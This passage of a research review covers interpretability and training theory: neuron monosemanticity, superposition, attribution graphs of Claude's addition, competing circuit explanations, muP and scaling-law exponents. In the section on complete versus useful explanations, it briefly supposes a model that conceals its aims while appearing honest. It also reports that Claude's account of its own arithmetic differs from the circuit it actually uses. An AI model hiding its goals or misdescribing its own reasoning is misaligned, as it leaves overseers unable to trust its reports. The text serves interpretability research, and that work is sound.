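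Neurons in recent models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata's 90% for Qwen counts these two *poles* separately. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and the two jobs may differ. The percentage also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A "Titanic" neuron's strong activations concern the ship, while its weak ones also concern other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

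### Replies to the essay

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected on 19 October. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. IBTimes UK quotes Nanda as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

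Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because naming what activates a neuron is a small part of explaining what a model does. Someone may know that a neuron detects "Colorado" without knowing how later layers use that information, or why the model gives a particular answer about Denver. Nanda says in the Hindustan Times article that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that responds to pointed objects might have an entirely different role when another neuron is also active. Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question, and that some people have taken his claims too far.

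Nanda's more serious objection to the branching hypothesis is that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network probably represents those meanings similarly. Unless someone measures that similarity independently, any mixture could be called a group of related meanings that nobody has recognised yet, and no neuron could count against the hypothesis.

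### Tests on other models

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like OLMoE, in which subnetworks called "experts" process each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron matters mainly when its activation is extreme.

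They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped its activations into *modes* with different roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is seldom about a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

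Its sparsity result is less impressive when the rise in loss is converted into compute. For a model like Chinchilla, the corrected formula equates a 2.9% rise in loss with training on roughly a sixth of the compute. This is only an indication, since the formula comes from different models. Even so, Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders applies here too, because an account that covers only the strongest activations leaves out something the model uses.

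inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
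| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The Goodfire paper had left one expert, which processes every token, out of its count. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. These figures come from a pseudonymous post. They concern only sparsity, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function. But they suggest that even with a perfect label for every neuron, explaining how a large model produced one token could require accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

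A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme provides more direct evidence on meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output explains the connection, because in both cases it makes "John" more probable.

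A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If training had packed unrelated concepts into that vector, the neuron would add some of each whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is better evidence against superposition in neurons than the share of neurons with a recognisable theme, although their method interprets the vectors as words and might miss concepts that are hard to express in words.

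In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders showed the same weakness in DeepMind's test, so it is not specific to neurons or to autoencoder features.

All these descriptions depend on the text that researchers use to study a neuron. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary web text may fail on a prompt unlike anything in that text, which is where a warning would be most useful.

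### Superposition outside the neurons

Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. The *residual stream* is the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, which every neuron reads from and writes to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the neurons.

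GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all, but its residual stream is only 1,600 numbers wide. If every neuron wrote a different concept to the stream, there would be 192 concepts for each number. Their directions could not all be at right angles, so at least some would have to overlap, which is called superposition. The need for overlap may be smaller in practice, since neurons can write similar things and later layers can reuse space. Still, neurons that each represent a single concept would make superposition in the stream more likely.

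This also limits what Cammarata's results imply for sparse autoencoders. Many of them are trained on the residual stream, where labelling neurons would not by itself separate overlapping features. The objections about random seeds and untrained networks still apply to autoencoders, whether or not the neurons are readable.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Examining a trained model gives only weak evidence about why properties share a neuron, because anyone who looks hard enough may find a connection between the properties. A better test would control the training data. Elhage's explanation depends on how often two properties occur together, and Cammarata's depends on how similar they are, so an experimenter could vary co-occurrence and similarity separately.

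| Two properties in the training data | If superposition is right | If branching is right |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, and often present together | mostly separate neurons | often the same neuron |
| Unrelated, and never present together | often the same neuron | mostly separate neurons |

The experimenter would train many networks with different seeds and save frequent checkpoints. Each network would have too few neurons to give every property its own, because with enough neurons neither explanation predicts much sharing. If superposition is the cause, the pairings of unrelated properties should look arbitrary and change from seed to seed, and later layers should contain weights that separate the properties again. If branching is the cause, a neuron should take on new properties one at a time, each close to one it already detects, and similar pairs should recur across seeds.

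The experimenter would have to choose the measure of similarity before looking at the neurons. In a real language model, it could compare activations in the preceding layer at an earlier checkpoint. For the "diy" neuron, the experimenter would take a checkpoint from before the neuron responded to "do it yourself" and rank thousands of phrases by how closely their activations in that layer resembled those for "diy". If branching is right, "do it yourself" should already be near the top of the list.

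## Whether a circuit explains a behaviour and why it was learned

To learn how a model combines neurons or features to produce an answer, researchers need more than a correct label for each one. They look for a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Induction heads and the network that adds numbers as angles are well-understood examples from small models. In larger models, researchers find it harder to be sure that a proposed circuit is the right one, because other circuits may pass the same tests. Even a correct circuit describes only the finished model and may reveal little about why training produced that circuit.

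### Testing a proposed circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit in three steps:

1. They propose which parts of the model cause a behaviour and how each part affects the next.
2. They predict what will happen if they change one part, for example by switching it off or giving it the value it has on another input.
3. They make the change in the real model and compare the result with the prediction.

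*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these steps to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If it does this by first identifying the state as Texas, replacing its Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. The model also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

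The result is convincing because the prediction was specific. If the researchers had only suppressed the Texas features and seen the answer get worse, the evidence would be weaker, because damage to many other parts of a model also makes its answers worse.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they find candidate circuits. Their method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. They build it as follows:

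1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. But it predicts the output of the model's feed-forward layers from their input, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward layers. The result is called the *replacement model*.
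3. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, with a reconstruction error of about 22% for Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add *error terms* that make up the difference, and copy the attention patterns from the original model.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, discard the features that hardly affect the answer, and group the rest by hand.

With attention fixed, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times the weight between them, and the later feature's input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" becomes active when its input exceeds 4. If it receives 2.4 from "ends in 6", 2.1 from "ends in 9" and 0.3 from an error term, its input is 4.8 and it becomes active. Without the contribution from "ends in 6", its input would be only 2.4 and it would stay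 inactive.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main pathways. One estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers and gives "near 92". The other uses only the last digits and computes that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Claude on this prompt. The error terms would have corrected any difference, so the matching output is not evidence that both take the same steps. The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself, setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values.

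| Features suppressed | What the graph predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | wrong last digit, size about right | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | wrong last digit, size about right | 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | weaker estimate of size, last-digit features unaffected | as predicted |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | uncertain last digit | answers spread over a range of about 5 |

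The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not reliably what it would change to. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, as expected if the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Some choices in the experiments also made agreement more likely. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, and they typically used the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that this way of intervening guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

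### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own rough judgement. They say even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some graphs fail because they treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them. When Claude correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than a feature for text following "(b)" leading to "B". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step depended on the attention pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

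In other cases, error terms hide the computation. Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts matter a lot.

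A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs while skipping some of its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a hand-built network. The network's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks that both are true. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. In effect, it had learned a list of the four inputs for which the answer is "true".

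The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In a simple version, one feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate features add 2. The transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by using an early feature in place of a later one. A version of the study on the forum LessWrong reports signs of this in Google's Gemma 2. Graphs made with a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly everything to the first two layers, whereas graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer gave all the layers similar importance. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows which steps Gemma actually takes.

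Later studies have extended the method to other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it to study whether models plan ahead, with a separate transcoder for each layer and up to 7,500 features per graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. A preliminary note in *Circuits Updates* by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

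### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

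They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can match several gates. For example, suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "true" and AND if the cutoff is 0.7, and both interpretations fit all the data.

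The team also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They required that changing an intermediate value in the network always had the same effect as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches with the network.

Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left the network with less spare capacity.

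These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has no effect, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model receives far more varied inputs. But researchers usually test a circuit on a narrow set of similar prompts, and a large model has many more parts that could form alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears there would have to show why.

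Different networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and others trained networks on modular addition, the task used in research on grokking. Some networks added the angles of the two numbers, as Nanda's did. Others averaged the positions of the two numbers on the circle. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a clock face, this method starts with 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. The point halfway between them lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Small changes in a network's settings or starting parameters could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both.

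Both methods give the right answers, but a network's confidence can show which one it uses. The point halfway between 9 and 5 on a clock face is half a radius from the centre, while the point halfway between 9 and 3 is the centre itself, which has no direction and so gives no information about the sum. A network that averages positions will therefore get a weaker signal from a circle when two numbers are nearly opposite on it, but a network that adds angles will not.

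### Predictions on unfamiliar inputs

When several explanations fit the known cases, researchers can look for new cases where the explanations predict different results. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing a proposed mechanism on inputs where it should still work but competing shortcuts would fail. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Tolga Bolukbasi and others, in which neurons seemed to represent simple concepts partly because the researchers had looked at too narrow a set of texts.

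The addition circuit in Claude passed a test of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The 36 is the volume number, and adding it to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

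Nobody designed the circuit's description with journals in mind, so this is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition. It is also hard to explain by memorised sums, because the text contains no plus sign and does not mention 1959. It is still unknown how the model detects that addition is needed in such a context.

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs cannot distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same output, such as multiplying by repeated addition and multiplying by the method taught in schools. To tell them apart, researchers have to change intermediate values inside the model, but Méloux and colleagues showed that even this may leave several candidates. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They suggest stricter criteria, including that an explanation should account for the parts of the network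 it leaves out.

### A correct circuit and the reason for it

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the circuit they found works differently. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Its explanation therefore isn't reliable evidence of how it adds.

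The circuit doesn't show why training led to this method rather than carrying. The model's architecture does explain why the model needs intermediate steps, such as features for particular pairs of digits. A feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push it above the threshold, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so too, since these pairs contain the same four numbers in the same positions. But many sets of intermediate steps would work, including ones that carry.

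Biderman and colleagues illustrate the gap between what a part does and why it exists with *class-selective neurons*, which respond mainly to one of an image classifier's categories, such as cats. In a 2021 paper, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need such neurons by adding a term to the loss that made neurons more or less selective. Reducing selectivity did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy, while increasing it made the networks much less accurate.

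This raised the question of why ordinary training produces selective neurons. In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and others tracked these neurons through the training of an image classifier. Many appeared during the first few passes through the data, then most of them disappeared. Switching them off damaged the network early in training but not at the end. Suppressing selectivity from the start also made the final network worse, but suppressing it later made little difference.

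The selective neurons in a finished classifier are mostly left over from an early phase of training when learning depended on them. Nobody could have learned this from the finished network, where the neurons seem useless or even harmful. It is still unclear how they help early training. In the BERT experiment on grammar, by contrast, briefly suppressing an attention pattern early in training slightly improved the finished model, so whether an early structure helps or hinders seems to depend on the case.

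These results show that being easy to interpret is not evidence that a neuron matters to the finished model. They don't show that the interpretable neurons in recent language models are useless, because class selectivity is narrower than having a single meaning.

### Circuits and features across checkpoints

Researchers can follow a circuit through training to investigate why it developed. In 2024, Curt Tigges and others traced the circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The algorithm stayed much the same once it had formed, but the attention heads that carried it out could change. Models of different sizes developed the same abilities after training on similar numbers of tokens.

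A particular head in layer 8 might copy names at one checkpoint but not at the next, even though some head still copies the name that appears once. Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at the level that stays the same. But they also cite cases in which the algorithm itself varies between runs, as it did in Zhong's networks, so researchers need to check whether it stays the same for each task.

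Features are harder to follow through training than attention heads because autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint can learn different dictionaries. If a feature is missing from a later dictionary, the model may still have it. A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by using one dictionary for several checkpoints. It reads their activations on the same text, computes a single list of features, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder. If a feature's decoder vector has length 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.1 at the second and 0.9 at the third, the feature mostly formed between the second and third.

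Two groups applied this to language models in 2025. Xuyang Ge and others found that many features in Pythia models began to form around the same point early in training, and that more complex ones tended to appear later. They describe an earlier phase in which the models mainly learned simple statistics of the text, which agrees with the work on n-grams. Deniz Bayazit and others also measured how much features at different checkpoints affected performance on grammatical tasks, since a feature can be present before the model relies on it.

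These studies can show when a feature appears and when it starts to matter, but not what caused it to form. A crosscoder is also a second network, trained with a sparsity penalty, so some of the continuity between checkpoints may come from the crosscoder rather than the model. To find a cause, researchers have to change the training, as Ranadive's team did. For Claude's addition circuit, they could train models on texts that always show the carrying step and see whether the same two pathways develop. Researchers could do this with small open models, but these may be too small for the results to apply to Claude.

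### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation needs to be. Some want to reverse-engineer a model's computation on any prompt, an approach called *ambitious* interpretability. Others favour *pragmatic* interpretability and accept partial explanations if they help with a particular task, such as detecting harmful requests.

Supporters of the ambitious approach worry about what a partial explanation leaves out. A model that calculates an answer and one that recalls it may behave alike on every test and then differ on a new problem. A model that conceals its aims could look like an honest one, and an explanation that skips intermediate steps might not distinguish them. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach in December 2025, arguing that basic understanding is more likely to remain useful for future models than methods that work on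 current ones.

The same month, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic approach. They had seen a simple linear probe beat sparse autoencoders on a practical task, and they wanted to use the simplest method that works and measure progress by results on tasks relevant to safety. They also doubted that anyone would fully reverse-engineer a large model in time to help make advanced AI safe. The existing graphs give insight on only about a quarter of prompts and still leave out most of what happens in the model, which supports that doubt.

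Both sides could accept predictions on unfamiliar inputs as a test, but they disagree about whether passing it is enough. In the LessWrong discussion of cross-layer transcoders, one commenter cared about a circuit's accuracy only if errors led to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that a description of the wrong multiplication method would still be wrong, even if that method always gave the same product as the real one.

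The commenter's standard seems sufficient for predicting a fixed model, but less clearly so when developers plan to change the model, because two models that behave identically may respond differently to the same fine-tuning. In practice, nobody can test a model on every unfamiliar input it will receive. The pragmatic side sees this as a reason to test a method on the situations that matter most, and the ambitious side as a reason not to rely on tests alone.

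A third possibility is to train models that are easier to explain. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI described small language models they had trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the right kind of quotation mark, they found small circuits that were both necessary and sufficient for the model to do the task. These models require far more compute than ordinary ones of similar ability. The circuits also explain only these models, and an ordinary model might do the same tasks differently.

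## Whether a general theory of training is within reach

Researchers have to trace circuits one model and one task at a time. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a more general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, is taking shape. It would treat training as a kind of motion, with gradients acting on the parameters much as forces act on objects.

### Aggregates and meanings

Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of progress. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks. Other networks become simpler when theorists treat them as infinitely wide or deep. Short formulas describe some measurements of real networks, as in scaling laws and the edge of stability. Theorists have also worked out how some *hyperparameters* (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate) should change with a model's size. Finally, networks trained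 in different ways often turn out alike.

The theory would mostly describe aggregate quantities such as the loss, which averages over many examples. The ideal gas law similarly relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of molecules, but it works well for a real container of gas. Many theorists suspect that a real network is likewise a rough approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis* and say that nobody has yet proved it or made it precise. It would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit that they could not get in any other way.

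Proponents of learning mechanics would leave the question of what a model's features mean to interpretability research. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. A complete mechanics might predict how fast a feature forms without showing that the feature stands for Texas. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They hope learning mechanics will show when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in a model's activation space.

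### A learning rate that carries over to larger models

The most useful result so far concerns the learning rate. Trying many learning rates on a large model takes too much compute, and the best rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. A single neuron that adds up n weighted inputs shows why. Suppose every input is 1 and each weight starts at either 1/√n or −1/√n, chosen at random. The positive and negative weights mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 1 in size, whatever n is. An update moves every weight in the direction that changes the sum as wanted, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With the Adam optimiser, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, so the sum changes by about nη.

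| Inputs, n | Typical size of sum at the start | Change in one step with η = 0.001 | η that gives a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |

In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out corrections of this kind for whole networks. Their method, *maximal update parameterisation* or *muP*, writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

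The theory supplies the exponent c, which is −1 for the neuron above, and a rule for scaling the starting weights. The developer tunes η₀ on a small model and uses the same value for the large one. Yang and Hu showed that if training neither explodes nor stalls as width increases, an infinitely wide network must end up in either the lazy or the rich regime. They designed muP to keep the network in the rich regime, where it learns new features.

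In 2022, Yang and others tested muP on transformers of different widths. With standard settings, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but with muP it stayed nearly constant.

The theory does not fully explain this success. It describes the limit of infinite width, so it implies that the best η₀ eventually settles as width grows, but not how soon. If it settled only at a width of a million, tuning a small model would be little help in choosing η₀ for one several thousand wide. The width of a real model is also much smaller than the number of examples it trains on, a case the infinite-width calculation does not describe. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a few statistics of the network settle quickly under muP and roughly determine the best settings, but this is only part of an explanation. There are also two ways to take a network to infinite depth. They lead transformers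 to different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not clear which matters more.

So muP predicts a good setting for a large run before it starts. Developers still have to find η₀ by trial, and the method doesn't predict which abilities the model will have.

### Scaling exponents as a test

Simon and colleagues propose a harder test, predicting the exponents of scaling laws from first principles. In the Chinchilla formula, these are a, for the number of parameters N, and b, for the number of training tokens D. If a is 0.34, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the part of the loss that depends on N to 46% of its previous value. If a is 0.17, it reduces it to 68%. A smaller coefficient reduces this part of the loss by the same proportion at every model size, while a larger exponent reduces it by a greater proportion as models grow.

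It can be hard to tell whether a theory matches the measured exponents, because they depend on how researchers fit them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of the Pythia models with and without a floor that the loss can't go below, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. When they refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.37 when they fitted all sizes together.

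### Dimension, skills and overlap

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the loss follows a power law, one of which is based on the dimension of the data. Suppose inputs vary in d independent ways, and a network approximates the right answers by dividing the input space into N small regions. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The error then falls as a power of N, and the exponent is smaller when d is larger. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious dimension in this sense. One could measure the dimension of a model's internal representations instead, but that would require training a model first.

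The 2023 proposal by Michaud and others, based on common and rare skills, gives a definite exponent. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a model learns the n most common skills. If each missing skill costs the same whenever it is needed, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it has not learned:

Σ k^(−(1+a)), summed over all k > n, ≈ n^(−a)/a

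With a = 0.1, learning ten times as many skills reduces the remaining loss to 10^(−0.1), or 79%, of its previous value. Halving the remaining loss takes 1,024 times as many skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, so a is also the exponent for model size.

The same assumptions also give an exponent for data. If a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). This exponent is always smaller than a. For a = 0.34 it is 0.25, close to the 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit. But the data exponent is larger than the size exponent both in the corrected fit (0.37 versus 0.35) and in Barkeshli's small language models (0.51 versus 0.35 on average). The simplest version of the theory seems to be wrong, although a modified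 version might work if rare skills need more parameters or fewer examples than common ones.

The third explanation is superposition, the overlap of features. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so doubling a model's width, m, halves the interference between features. In 2025, Yizhou Liu and others argued that part of the loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/m, largely regardless of how common each feature is.

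Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, built a more general claim on this result. A transformer's parameter count N is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width m. If width and depth grow in proportion, m grows as the cube root of N, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). They argue that the part of the loss due to limited depth behaves the same way. The exponent for data is also 1/3, because gradients get very small as a model's predictions approach certainty, so each halving of the remaining training-related loss takes eight times as many updates. In their view, the data mainly affect the coefficients.

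Both corrected Chinchilla exponents are close to 1/3, which supports this claim. But the exponents vary considerably with the fitting method, which weakens this evidence. Liu and Gore also fix the exponents at 1/3 in their main fits and adjust only the coefficients, though they report that letting the exponents vary works well too. They say their hypothesis needs more checking.

Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence against both the skills theory and the fixed exponents. They trained transformers to predict random walks among about 8,000 points, joined at random by some 50,000 links. Nothing in these data followed a power law, but the loss still did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A scaling law therefore doesn't require unequal skill frequencies. They then trained two-layer transformers on text of increasing complexity. The size exponent was 0.98 for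 text generated from bigram statistics, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and about 0.5 for real text. The training settings were the same each time, so the exponent seems to depend on the data, at least in models this shallow.

### Predicting an exponent from text

The most direct attempt to pass Simon's test is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They consider models limited only by the amount of training data. Their argument has three steps:

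1. Two tokens that are n positions apart are correlated, and the correlation fades as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens can reveal a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. The uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ) when a reader can use n earlier tokens.
3. Putting the longest usable distance into the second formula gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

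They measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore lengthen the usable context 3.7 times and leave 65% of the reducible loss. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. The losses of small transformers trained from scratch agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested. The loss curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single line when the team rescaled them according to the theory, which is a stricter check than matching one slope.

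This is a substantial success, but "from first principles" overstates it somewhat. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because almost every long passage is unique, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the prediction still depends on measurements from trained models. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach, which the team supported with direct measurements only for short contexts. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while commercial models can take in more than 100,000. The theory also has no exponent for model size.

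Cagnetta's exponents are well below Liu and Gore's 1/3 and differ between the two sets of text. The two theories may conflict less sharply than this suggests, because Cagnetta's curves show the total loss, while Liu and Gore subtract a floor. Subtracting the floor nearly doubled the exponent for Pythia. Applying both methods to the same training runs would show how much disagreement remains.

### Whether the architecture or optimiser matters

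If exponents also depend on the optimiser, describing the data will not be enough to predict them. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found a large effect in a simplified network whose features stay fixed. With data meant to resemble language, the size exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for an idealised method that corrects fully for curvature. Doubling the model's size therefore reduces the loss by 8% with gradient descent and 19% with the idealised method. The paper did not test language models.

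Evidence from real language models suggests instead that changing the optimizer doesn't change the exponent. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the exponent for compute was about 0.05 with AdamW (a common version of Adam), Muon and a modified Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, so Muon improved only the coefficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found different exponents for AdamW and Muon, and its formulas predict that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters. But with 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That gap is smaller than the typical error of either fit, so it is weak evidence that the exponents differ.

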